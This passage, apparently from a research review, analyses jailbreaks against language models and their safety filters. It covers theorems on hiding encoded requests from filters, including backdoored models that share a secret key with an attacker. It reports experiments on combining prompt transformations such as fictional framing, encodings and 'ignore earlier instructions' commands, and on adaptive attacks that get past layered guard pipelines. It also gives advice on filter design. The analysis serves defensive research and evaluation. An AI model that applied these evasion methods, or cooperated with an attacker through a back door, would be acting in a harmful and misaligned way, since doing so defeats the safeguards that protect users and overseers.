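The attack in the proof is itself a combined attack, since it hides an encoded request inside an innocent-looking prompt. The theorem also formalises Wei and colleagues' argument for safety-capability parity. It doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, which Ball and colleagues argue would be pointless because a developer could use it in place of the model. But Ding and colleagues' self-checks suggest that a slow check by an equally capable model, or even the same one, can still be useful, since models often recognised harmful requests that they went on to answer.

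Two extensions of the theorem assume a more powerful filter. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with more computing time than the model cannot detect the hidden requests, provided the filter can't break standard encryption. This requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, as one with a deliberate back door would.

The other extension covers filters that rewrite prompts, such as the paraphrasing defence. Ball and colleagues link this case to watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewriting, an attacker can put it in an innocent-looking prompt, and a model that has the secret key can detect it and produce harmful output in response. A filter limited to that kind of rewriting cannot remove the signal. The result is conditional because nobody has yet built a watermark that is fully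 proven to survive such rewriting.

### Harmful answers that remain possible

The starting point in Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, is safety training. They call training "support-preserving" if every answer that was possible before it remains possible afterwards. Write *P*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *P*′ for the probability after training. The condition is

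*P*(*y* | *x*) > 0 ⇒ *P*′(*y* | *x*) > 0.

Their opening theorem is that if harmful answers had some probability before such training, they still have some afterwards. For example, training that makes a one-in-100 answer a million times rarer leaves a chance of one in 100 million. The proof adds up the new probabilities of the harmful answers, and a sum of positive numbers is positive. The proof is correct, but the theorem almost repeats its assumption. The theorem also gives no minimum probability, and it doesn't apply if the service removes very unlikely words from the choices.

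Dutt and colleagues' next theorem adds a filter and compares it with an ideal one that removes every harmful answer and leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. They assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse and which most cryptography requires. Under this assumption, they describe a family of models for which every efficient filter without access to the model's internals falls short of the ideal by at least some fixed amount. A secret key determines which answers count as harmful, and without the key the labels look random. A filter that came close to the ideal could tell these labels from truly random ones and so break the encryption. Like Ball and colleagues' theorem, the result depends on a special construction.

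Another theorem applies when the filter can learn only from *m* averages, such as the share of answers with some feature. The difficulty of the problem is measured by *d*, the largest number of cases for which every combination of harmful and harmless labels fits some possible definition of harm. Dutt and colleagues state that, for some set of definitions and some mix of prompts, the remaining probability of harm is at least proportional to *d*/*m*. Their sketch of a proof imagines several possible worlds that produce the same averages but differ in which answers are harmful, so no single policy works for all of them. This lower bound is not permanent, because it falls as *m* grows.

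Dutt and colleagues combine these results into the broader claim that, for any fixed number of queries *q*, every filter leaves a harmful rate above some positive constant. As worded, this seems not to hold for a filter that refuses everything, which is useless but has a harmful rate of zero. The *d*/*m* bound has the same problem, but the comparison with an ideal filter avoids it because the ideal filter keeps harmless answers.

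The claim does hold if the filter must always return one of *q* answers sampled from the model. If each answer is harmful with probability *h*, independently of the others, all *q* are harmful with probability *h*^*q*, and the filter has no safe choice. With *h* at 10 per cent and four samples, that happens once in 10,000 prompts, though a real filter could refuse instead of returning a harmful answer.

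Dutt and colleagues' experiments do not establish a minimum harmful rate either. They put filters around several models and allowed up to 64 queries per prompt. For the largest, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the harmful rate with one type of filter fell from 24 per cent with one query to 12 per cent with 16 and 9 per cent with 64. The rate was still falling at the end for every model and filter type they tabulated, although they describe the result as a plateau above zero. They also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, so some of the remaining harmful answers may be mislabelled.

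### Worst cases and average errors

The theorems about filters describe worst cases. They show that for some model, or some definition of harm, every filter of a certain kind fails. They don't give the miss rate of a particular guard model on the messages people send it, or the time and money an attacker would need to get past it. They also don't compare single transformations with combinations, so they don't show whether a second disguise makes an attack more likely to succeed.

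*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows with a short calculation that a good average error rate isn't enough either. Suppose attackers account for a share α of all uses and get a forbidden answer past the filter with probability σ, and each such answer causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, whatever the filter's average accuracy. Both α and σ have to be measured, but if, for example, one message in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, a service that handles a million messages a day gives out 50 forbidden answers daily.

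### Whether output filters escape

An output filter has an advantage over an input filter because it can read the harmful content itself. But Ball and colleagues proved a similar theorem for filters that see both the prompt and the answer. For any model whose answers vary enough, there is a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

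The proof again hides a locked message in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking text, which this time is the model's answer. The definition of harm depends on the contents of the locked message, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that definition. It represents consequences that become clear only in the world. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They also acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge.

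Most jailbreaks are closer to the easy case. The harm in this proof is hidden from everyone with limited computing time, including the user. But someone who asks for malware needs an answer they can use, so they must be able to recover the content with an ordinary computer. The theorem therefore better describes an untrustworthy model giving advice with hidden consequences than a chatbot giving a user forbidden instructions.

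Output filters still have trouble with encoded answers, which the user can decode but the filter may not be able to. An exchange classifier has a better chance because it also processes the user's instruction to encode the answer. If the attacker has disguised that instruction too, the classifier faces the same problem as an input guard. It could block every answer it cannot decode, but it would then refuse programmers and others with legitimate reasons to ask for encoded text.

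Amer and colleagues ask whether any filter, with no limit on its running time, could block every forbidden answer and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite text, such a filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a text breaks the policy. A program that decides the policy can serve as the filter. Conversely, a perfect filter can be used to build a program that decides the policy. To classify a text, the program searches through prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, then runs the filter on it.

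The ban on "purple" is decidable because a program can search for the word. A ban on all code that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable, because a program may run for ever and no general method can predict what every program will do. Every filter for such a rule misjudges infinitely many texts. *LLM Censorship* used a similar argument in 2023, but conceded that the argument does not strictly apply to real computers because their memory is limited.

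A length limit on answers also removes the obstacle in principle, because the forbidden texts then form a finite list, even if nobody knows how to write it. A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still have a low error rate. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks an arbitrarily small share of permitted ones. This filter passes a long enough finite list of permitted texts and blocks everything else. The proof does not provide a general way to compile that list.

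When the harm is an action, a system can do better by checking the action instead of the text that requests it. A monitor that sees every step of a running program can stop it just before a listed harmful action, without having to predict what the program will do. This requires a complete list of harmful actions and the ability to intercept each one, so it could stop an AI agent from deleting a database but not a chatbot from explaining how to delete one.

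Amer and colleagues exclude attacks that assemble a forbidden result from several permitted answers, such as the two halves of "purple". Even a filter that is perfect by their definition would not stop these attacks.

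## Experiments on pairs of prompt transformations

In a study from May 2026, Bugnot and colleagues tested whether adding a second transformation makes an attack more likely to succeed. They applied transformations in pairs and compared each pair with its two transformations used alone. Researchers had already chained text encodings in 2024, but mainly to find attacks that worked rather than to measure how the encodings affected each other.

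The study used 12 common transformations, including translation, encoding, role-play and fictional framing. A language model carried out each one by following written instructions. To make a pair, Bugnot and colleagues had a second rewriter transform the first rewriter's output instead of the original request. Applying all 132 ordered pairs to 520 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, makes 68,640 prompts per model. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model, with their default settings.

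### Completeness and validity

Rewriting a request twice doesn't guarantee that the result contains two transformations. A paraphraser may tidy up deliberate misspellings, for example, and leave an ordinary paraphrase. Bugnot and colleagues therefore tested each prompt for completeness. If *p* is the original request and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the transformations, the finished prompt is *p*₂ = *M*₂(*M*₁(*p*)), and

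complete(*p*₂) = (*M*₁ is present in *p*₂) and (*M*₂ is present in *p*₂).

The classifiers were language models, one for each transformation. They agreed with human labels 92 per cent of the time on 266 test prompts, all versions of the same harmful request. If their errors are independent, both classifiers are correct on a given prompt about 84 per cent of the time.

Validity concerns success rates. An attack counted as successful only if one judge model called the answer unsafe and another found that it did what the original request asked. With *S* for the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, a pair is valid if

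*S*(*M*₁ then *M*₂) > max(*S*(*M*₁), *S*(*M*₂)).

A pair whose parts succeed on 8 and 15 per cent of requests therefore has to exceed 15 per cent. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's success rate only over complete prompts, because the others were not really combinations. They also dropped every pair with fewer complete prompts than the median for that model, to avoid rates based on only a few prompts. The median on DeepSeek was 134 out of 520.

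### What the pairs achieved

Fictional framing was the only transformation that had much effect by itself. It accounted for about 44 per cent of the average success rate on DeepSeek, 39 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 55 per cent on GPT-4 Turbo.

| Success with one prompt per request, per cent | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 transformations | 11.9 | 14.8 | 7.0 |
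| Fictional framing | 63.1 | 69.9 | 46.6 |
| Average of the other 11 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 3.4 |

Many pairs failed before they reached the target model because one transformation cancelled the other. This happened mainly when the first transformation changed the prompt's form by scrambling or encoding the text. The next rewriter's output was then often missing one or both transformations. Framings that use moral arguments combined more easily, and pairs that included one kept both transformations in about 420 of 520 prompts on average.

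A pair could fail even when both transformations survived the rewriting. One group of pairs combined a command to ignore earlier instructions with a change of form or wording. Both parts survived in 338 of 520 prompts on average, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76 per cent of the time. Other pairs showed interference, where both transformations survive but the pair does worse than the better one alone. Interference usually involved fictional framing, which worked better alone than with a second transformation before or after it.

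Reinforcement, where both transformations survive and the pair succeeds more often than either alone, was uncommon. Depending on the model, only 5 to 14 per cent of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. These percentages count the dropped pairs as failures. Bugnot and colleagues compared success rates for only about half the pairs, and 10 to 28 per cent of those passed.

They found no pair that helped on all three models. One of their tables marks a pair as a gain on every model, which appears to contradict this, but the table fits the text if it compares the pair with its first transformation alone.

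### A gain over which part?

Suppose a weak framing works on 10 per cent of requests, a strong one on 60 per cent, and the two together on 45 per cent. The pair is 35 points better than the weak framing but 15 points worse than the strong one, so it fails the validity test, and a defender learns only that the strong framing works.

In their results section, Bugnot and colleagues attribute most of the apparent gains to cases where adding fiction to a weaker transformation raised that transformation's success rate, but not above the rate for fiction alone. Yet in the discussion they call fiction an "amplifier" and list it among the sources of "synergistic" gains. They also give an example in which fiction comes first, an order that their results describe as generally worse than fiction alone. The results are the better guide because they are based on the study's own test.

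If the results are right, nearly every pair that passed was made from two transformations that each worked on fewer than a quarter of requests. Passing the validity test also does not depend on the size of the gain, so a rise from 1 to 3 per cent counts as a pass, as does a rise from 20 to 60 per cent.

### Other baselines for interaction

One standard way to evaluate a drug combination in pharmacology is to compare it with the most effective of its drugs alone. *Unveiling the critical roles of cellular metabolism suppression in antibiotic tolerance* gives the formula as the combined effect minus the largest single effect. Applied to jailbreaks, this comparison shows whether someone who can send only one message should combine transformations or use the better one alone.

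Someone with two messages could try each transformation separately, so a combination has more to beat. Simply adding the success rates won't do, because parts that work on 60 and 70 per cent of requests cannot work on 130 per cent together. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) describes the usual solution, called Bliss independence, which assumes that the parts act independently:

*E*(A and B) = *E*(A) + *E*(B) − *E*(A)*E*(B).

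Multiplying the two transformations' failure rates and subtracting the result from one gives an estimate of how often at least one of two separate attempts would succeed. This estimate is probably too high, because requests that a model is less likely to refuse tend to succeed under both transformations. A researcher with results for every request can instead count how many succeeded under at least one transformation.

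Two other baselines start from the success rate of the undisguised request. The additive baseline adds the percentage-point increase from each transformation to that rate. The log-odds baseline multiplies the odds of success by the factor by which each transformation changes them. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that the effects of several cues in a prompt were largely additive in log-odds, though its experiments concerned a model's choice of output, not jailbreaks.

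Suppose 5 of 100 undisguised requests succeed, 10 succeed with transformation A, 20 with transformation B, and 25 with both. The interaction effect depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Expected successes per 100 | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better part | 20 | +5 |
| Additive | 5 + 5 + 15 = 25 | 0 |
| Bliss independence | 10 + 20 − 2 = 28 | −3 |
| Log-odds | 34.5 | −9.5 |

The last row uses odds of 1 to 19 for an undisguised request and 1 to 9 with A, so A multiplies the odds by 19/9. Multiplying B's odds of 1 to 4 by the same amount gives 19 to 36, a probability of 34.5 per cent.

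So the same 25 successes can count as reinforcement, interference or neither, depending on the baseline. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) describes how researchers meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992 agreed to name the baseline whenever they claimed synergy. Jailbreak researchers would benefit from doing the same.

The most useful figure for a filter designer may be the number of requests that succeed with the combination but with neither transformation alone, since tests of single transformations miss these requests. Average success rates aren't enough to calculate this number, though they sometimes set a minimum, as with the four requests in Wei and colleagues' 2023 results. Bugnot and colleagues' table of rates for single transformations also has no entry for undisguised requests, so the additive and log-odds baselines can't be calculated from it.

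### Parts written to fit together

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions for the reply. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, including undisguised requests with none of them. They used four open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters and took the requests from AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench.

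The original analysis covered three of the models. On average, 13.9 per cent of undisguised requests obtained harmful help. Two of the parts raised this to 19.3 and 26.4 per cent when added separately, and to 65.8 per cent when added together. The combined rate is far above every baseline in the table; even Bliss independence would predict only about 41 per cent. The two single rates add up to 45.7 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of requests must have succeeded with both parts but failed with each alone.

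For all four models, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the interaction from the additive baseline:

[*S*(A and B) − *S*(B)] − [*S*(A) − *S*(neither)].

The interaction between two of the transformations was +35.0 percentage points, but it became −9.2 points when every prompt also included the third. The sign of an interaction between two transformations can therefore depend on a third. The third transformation may have already raised the success rates, leaving less room for the other two to reinforce each other.

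The researchers' records mark 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain. If all the uncertain and unclassified labels were wrong in the least favourable way, either interaction could have the opposite sign. Even in this worst case, which is not an estimate of the error, each of the two parts still increased harmful answers when added to the other.

This large interaction seems to conflict with Bugnot and colleagues' study, in which reinforcement was rare. The way the prompts were made probably explains much of the difference. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their parts to fit around a request in a fixed order, so no part could erase another. An automatic rewriter works on whatever text the previous one produced, even if that text makes no sense. The low pass rate for chained pairs is therefore partly due to the rewriting tools, which makes it weaker evidence of how well models resist combinations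 in general.

People who write jailbreaks by hand also choose parts that suit each other. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators found more than one technique in most of the jailbreak conversations they labelled. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests such combinations on current models, describes jailbreaks as usually combining several techniques. But the three parts of a role-play prompt all change the framing, so Chowdhury and colleagues' result may not hold when a change of framing is combined with a change of form.

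### Chance, selection and judging errors

Bugnot and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the pairs and do not correct for the number of comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a significance test as the minimum requirement for generalising from a difference between two rates.

A pair passes the validity test whenever its measured success rate is higher than that of its better part, so it can pass by luck. If both truly succeed on 10 per cent of requests, the part's measured rate over 520 requests will usually be within 2.6 points of 10 per cent, and the pair's rate over 134 complete prompts will usually be within about 5 points. The pair would then pass nearly half the time. If 20 of the roughly 66 pairs in the comparison were exactly as good as their better parts, about nine would pass without any real gain. The study reported between 7 and 18 passes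 per model.

With these numbers, a pair would need a lead of about 5 points to pass a conventional test at the 5 per cent level, or about 10 points after a standard correction for 132 comparisons. All the attacks started from the same requests, so a test that compared results request by request could detect smaller gains. Bugnot and colleagues call some of the reported gains substantial, so these may be large enough to pass either test.

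Chance could also explain why no pair helped on all three models. If, say, 18, 12 and 7 of 66 pairs passed on the three models and the passes fell at random, at least one pair would pass on all three only about 30 per cent of the time. The finding is as consistent with random passes as it is with each model having its own weaknesses.

Selection is another problem, because the rate for a pair covers only its complete prompts, while the rates for its parts cover all 520. For example, if half the requests are mild and half are severe, and each transformation works on 20 per cent of the mild requests and none of the severe ones, each part has an overall rate of 10 per cent. If the rewriters keep both transformations only for mild requests, the pair scores 20 per cent and passes the validity test even if the second transformation adds nothing.

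This could happen if rewriters soften or refuse severe requests, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did in Jain and colleagues' paraphrasing defence. Calculating the rates for each transformation alone on the same requests as the pair would correct for this. The selection also matters to an attacker, because a pair that works on 30 per cent of its 134 complete prompts succeeds on 40 of the 520 requests, or 8 per cent.

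Judging errors can create gains too. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect as

measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Suppose a single transformation and a pair both truly succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of harmful answers. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless answers to the single transformation but 5 per cent of those to the pair, the measured rates will be about 5 and 9 per cent.

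Such a difference is plausible because a prompt that confuses the target may produce odd answers that a judge misclassifies. Bugnot and colleagues' judge of unsafe answers was right on 94 per cent of a separate set of 10,798 labelled texts, but this doesn't show whether it was equally accurate for every transformation. Requiring a second judge to agree should have removed some false successes. Several single transformations scored zero or nearly zero, so the judges evidently didn't mistake many plain refusals for harmful answers.

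A score of zero can also mislead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. It takes 138 requests without a harmful answer to halve the odds that the higher rate is correct, and 458 to cut them to a tenth. The full set of 520 is enough for either, but the median DeepSeek pair has 134 complete prompts, just short of the 138 needed to halve the odds. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, so a set of similar requests provides less evidence than its size suggests.

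### From pairs to filter design

Bugnot and colleagues advise designing defences for combinations, but their evidence is indirect because they tested no separate filter. Their results reflect the models' own refusals and any screening the developers had built into their services.

To explain the risk to filters, they imagine one that blocks deliberately garbled text but misses a mixture of garbling and fiction. This could happen if the filter recognises only a particular pattern of garbling and the story changes that pattern. But if the filter can still recognise the garbling, adding a story should not get the prompt through.

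The completeness classifiers usually recognised individual transformations in prompts that had been through two rewriters. This is limited evidence that a second transformation does not generally hide the first from a model that is looking for it. But the classifiers detected disguises, not harm. The accuracy check also included no honest translations or stories, so it does not measure how many ordinary users such a detector would block.

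The results are more useful for deciding what to test. Developers cannot assume that the pairs that work best against one model will also work best against another, even if chance exaggerated the differences in this study. They should also address a strong single transformation before searching through combinations. On these three models, a defence that stopped fictional framing would have removed the most successful of the 12 attacks and the main source of the apparent gains from pairing. The remaining pairs would then need retesting, because training a model against one framing could change how it responds to the others.

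The three models are also from earlier generations. Bugnot and colleagues chose them because they refused direct requests without blocking every weak transformation, and because newer systems often have more aggressive safeguards. This was reasonable for studying interactions, since interference cannot show up when every rate is already zero. But it makes 5 to 14 per cent a poor estimate of how often pairs would work on a current model, where the rate could be higher or lower.

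The attacker in the study was also weak, since it applied two transformations in a fixed order and did not adapt to refusals. Bugnot and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on the threat from combinations. An attacker who can retry needs only one pair to work, so repeated attempts against a defended model are a harder test than any in this experiment.

To test the advice to filter designers directly, researchers could send each request in four versions (undisguised, with each transformation alone, and with both), first without the filter and then with it. Applying the same transformations to harmless requests would show whether the filter detects a harmful purpose or simply blocks translations and stories. With results for each request, researchers could count the harmful requests that pass the filter only when both transformations are applied, and the harmless requests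 that it blocks.

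## Experiments that test filters against strong and combined attacks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) differed from Bugnot and colleagues by adding filters before and after the model. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, they ran ten published jailbreak methods against the whole pipeline. Nearly every method was detected by at least one filter. The researchers concluded that earlier studies, which had mostly tested unfiltered models, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

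### Published jailbreaks against a whole pipeline

Xin and colleagues merged several public test sets and removed overlapping requests, which left 417 harmful ones. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with one about how bomb technology has evolved. The seven target models were five small open ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

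The six filters were Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3. Prompt Guard and InjecGuard are classifiers trained to spot jailbreaks and planted instructions. GradSafe examines how a model's parameters would change if the model were trained to comply with the prompt. o3 is a general reasoning model from OpenAI. The table gives the filters' results on undisguised requests.

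| Filter | Harmful requests flagged (recall), per cent | Flagged requests that were harmful (precision), per cent | Harmless requests flagged, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96 | 94 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77 | 94 | 5 |
| GradSafe | 98 | 89 | 12 |
| o3 | 99 | 88 | 14 |
| InjecGuard | 46 | 87 | 6 |
| Prompt Guard | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Prompt Guard detected almost every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request in the set. If the main finding depended on Prompt Guard, it would show only that a filter can stop all jailbreaks by blocking everything. The result for o3 is more informative. o3 missed at most about 9 per cent of the prompts from any one attack on any one model, though it flagged one in seven harmless requests.

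Llama Guard had the best balance on undisguised requests, but its miss rate on attacks ranged from zero to 48 per cent. The filters also differed greatly on the same attack. GradSafe caught none of the prompts from one encoding method, while o3 caught nearly all. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a filter needs to understand whatever the model can, but o3 may also have reacted to the strange form of the prompts. The false positive rates come from undisguised requests, so they don't show whether o3 would let through a harmless request in the same encoding.

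The precision figures would be much lower in ordinary use because half the test requests were harmful. If one message in 1,000 were harmful and Llama Guard kept the same error rates, it would flag about one harmful message and 60 harmless ones in every 1,000, a precision of under 2 per cent. Its false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary messages, few of which mention bombs or suicide, but even a rate of 0.6 per cent would mean six false alarms for each harmful message it caught.

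The study also counts a miss whenever neither the input check nor the output check flagged anything, even if the model refused and there was nothing harmful to flag. A miss is therefore not always a successful attack. On GPT-4o, for example, Llama Guard missed 13 per cent of the prompts from one attack, but that attack obtained harmful answers to only 5 per cent of requests, so at most 5 per cent can have got through the whole system.

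Xin and colleagues ran the attacks as published and scored one finished prompt or conversation per request. Several of the methods already mix techniques, such as rewording a request and placing it in a scenario, and some adjust their prompts when the target model refuses. But the researchers did not combine the methods with each other or adapt them to the filters, and their budget did not allow many attempts. The study is good evidence that filters stop people who reuse known jailbreaks, but it provides much less evidence about attackers who know there is a filter and try to get round it.

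The most reliable filter, o3, was also slow and expensive. According to the paper's table, it took 7.2 seconds and cost about one US cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. (The text labels the same figures as milliseconds, which is implausible for a reasoning model.) At a million conversations a day, o3 would cost roughly $9,600 daily.

### Which checkpoint fails

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, examined where the defences of commercial models fail. They divided each system into four checkpoints, by whether a check applies to the input or the output and whether it looks for literal wording or intent. They designed 13 evasion techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

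The attacks succeeded in 22.6 per cent of tests when each test was counted as a success or a failure. They scored 52.7 per cent on a weighted measure that also gives credit for answers that leak some harmful information. On that measure, techniques aimed at literal checks on the input scored 13 per cent, while those aimed at checks on the output scored 72 to 79 per cent. If the diagnosis is right, developers should work on their output checks before adding to their lists of suspicious words.

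The diagnosis is uncertain because Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could not see the developers' defences and inferred the checkpoints from how the models behaved. A technique meant to evade an output check still has to get past the input checks and the model's own training. When it succeeds, the output check may have failed, or there may not have been one. The weighted score also depends on how much a partial answer counts. The techniques target the checkpoints separately, so the results don't show whether a prompt aimed at two of them would do better.

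### Attackers who adapt to the filter

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences using attacks that adapted to them. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that a staged attack on a pipeline of filters succeeded on 71 per cent of a set of severe requests, using up to 40 rewordings of each. The best earlier attack had succeeded on none of them.

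These results are compatible with Xin and colleagues' findings. The pipeline that STACK defeated had stopped every known attack that McKenzie and colleagues tried on the severe requests. A test with known attacks measures protection against people who reuse those attacks, and a defence can get a perfect score on it yet fail once someone studies the defence.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources who could also see some filters' confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not try to measure how hard that would be. Their attack success rates therefore don't predict how often ordinary users would succeed against a commercial service. They still recommend filters as a limited part of a defence because filters block unsophisticated attacks. They also say that adding more detectors does not solve the underlying problem, although their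 main evaluation tested each defence separately.

STACK tested a pipeline with an input guard and an output guard. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filters blocked 15 per cent of harmless requests, which they considered too strict for most uses. The staged attack still succeeded at these settings, but less often than the best earlier attack did on the same model without filters, so the filters provided some protection.

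The strongest filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model given a few examples in its prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, a specialised guard model that Google had trained from the same base model.

### Giving attackers less information

The stronger version of STACK relied on knowing which part of the pipeline had blocked a message. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend making all refusals look alike, whether they come from a filter or the model. One way is to have the protected model write the refusal when a filter blocks something. But an honest user whose message was wrongly refused then gets no clue why. The developer can still record the real reason privately, which it needs to find false positives.

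Response times can also reveal where a message was blocked, because an input guard can reject a message before the model starts to answer. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every stage even when an earlier one has flagged the message. If an input guard blocks 2 per cent of messages, the service would generate answers to those messages and discard them, adding roughly 2 per cent to the cost of generating answers. Someone could raise this cost by deliberately sending many messages that the guard blocks. Running every stage may not hide all timing differences, since a full answer takes longer to generate than a short refusal.

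Hiding which stage blocked a request does not stop an attacker who practises on a substitute pipeline. In a second version of STACK, the researchers developed attacks against different filters and then used them on the target, where they succeeded on 33 per cent of requests. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising attacks by testing them on the target's individual components, so an attacker who could query only the complete system might do worse or need more attempts. The difference between this result and the first version's 71 per cent doesn't measure the benefit of hiding the stage, because the researchers also developed the attacks differently in the two versions.

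To make such transfers harder, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to restrict access to their guard models, which includes not releasing the weights of closely related models or offering those models through a public moderation service. They also recommend making guard models different from any model an attacker could practise on, by training them on private data or starting from a non-public base model. The reasoning is the same as in the theoretical work on layered filters, where attacks carry over between models that share structure.

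Secrecy makes outside testing harder. Nasr and colleagues urge academic researchers to make their defences easy for others to attack, for example by publishing the code, and say testers at AI companies should know the details of any defences. A company can follow both sets of advice by keeping its guard models private but giving selected testers full access. Outsiders would then have to trust those testers' reports.

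The pipeline's output guard received only the answer, not the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues chose this design because text that fools the input guard might also fool an exchange classifier, which reads the attacker's message along with the answer. Without the prompt, the output guard has less context for judging ambiguous answers, and the researchers expect real pipelines to use exchange classifiers for those.

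A guard can also read the answer as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would not work against such a guard, because it reads the harmful content before any text meant to mislead it. But if the service shows each part of the answer before the guard has finished, users may see the beginning of a harmful answer and could piece together much of the rest over several conversations.

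### Success within a number of attempts

An attacker can also keep trying without learning anything about the filter. Zhang and colleagues measured this by making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and storing all the answers. For a request with *M* stored answers, *k* of them harmful, the chance that *N* answers picked at random include at least one harmful one is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

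where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The average over all requests is the success rate within *N* attempts. If 2 of 100 answers are harmful, for example, an attacker with ten attempts has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one of them. With 100 attempts, a single harmful answer is enough for the request to count as lost.

This calculation works even if some requests are easier than others, but the attempts must differ. Zhang and colleagues found that in some of their early tests they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with randomness switched off, so the 100 attempts were effectively one attempt. They repeated the experiments and now recommend reporting how many distinct answers each request produced.

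The average success rate of single attempts does not show how failures are distributed across requests, which can differ greatly between filters. In a test on one small model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, Ding and colleagues' self-check, SAGE, stopped 99.8 per cent of the 10,000 attempts, and Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6 per cent. But at least one attempt got past SAGE on 12 of the requests and past Llama Guard on 10.

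SAGE let through about 23 harmful answers across 12 requests, while Llama Guard let through about 444 across 10. Someone who tried once would have been far more likely to succeed against Llama Guard, but someone who could try 100 times would have done about equally well against either. The difference between 12 and 10 requests is too small to show which defence is better. These rates include attempts that the model itself refused, so they measure the protected system as a whole.

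### Separating the verdict from the answer

SAGE produces its verdict and its answer in a single generation, so each attempt gets a new verdict, whereas a separate guard with randomness switched off always gives the same prompt the same verdict.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by switching off randomness in the protected model. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, in which a separate model judges each prompt without randomness. The attacker sent the same encoded prompt each time. Each pair in the table gives the number of requests on which the defence failed, first with normal randomness and then without it.

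| Size of protected model, parameters | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| 8 billion | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| 9 billion | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| 70 billion | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On the model with 8 billion parameters, SAGE's losses fell by 73 per cent when randomness was turned off, compared with 38 per cent for SelfDefend and 14 per cent without a defence. SAGE's losses also fell proportionally more than SelfDefend's on the other models, but the difference on the largest one could be due to chance.

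A different model produced SelfDefend's verdict, so the protected model's randomness could not change it, and the experiment was bound to show some advantage for the fixed verdict. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say the size of the effect is the useful result. Removing randomness reduced SAGE's losses much more than those of the unprotected models, which suggests that sampling the verdict again gave attackers a substantial extra chance.

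They advise developers not to combine screening and answering in one generation. The table suggests that this removes one weakness, but not that separate checks always protect better. With normal randomness, SAGE failed on fewer requests than SelfDefend on two of the four models. A separate call also doesn't help much if the model is bad at judging. Another defence had the protected model judge its own answers in a second call, and it failed on 58 to 97 of 100 requests on the three smaller models.

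A separate guard is also more predictable. SelfDefend blocked 81 to 82 per cent of attempts on all three smaller models, because it received the same prompts each time. When the models judged their own answers, they blocked between 19 and 74 per cent. A developer can therefore test a separate input guard once on a set of prompts and use the result for several models, but still has to test each model on the prompts that get through.

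Changing SAGE's instructions did not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried one version that required a clear final verdict and another that asked only for a verdict, without an analysis. Both versions weakened the defence on all four models, by 2 to 64 requests, although the researchers had predicted that both would strengthen it.

### More than the sum of the parts?

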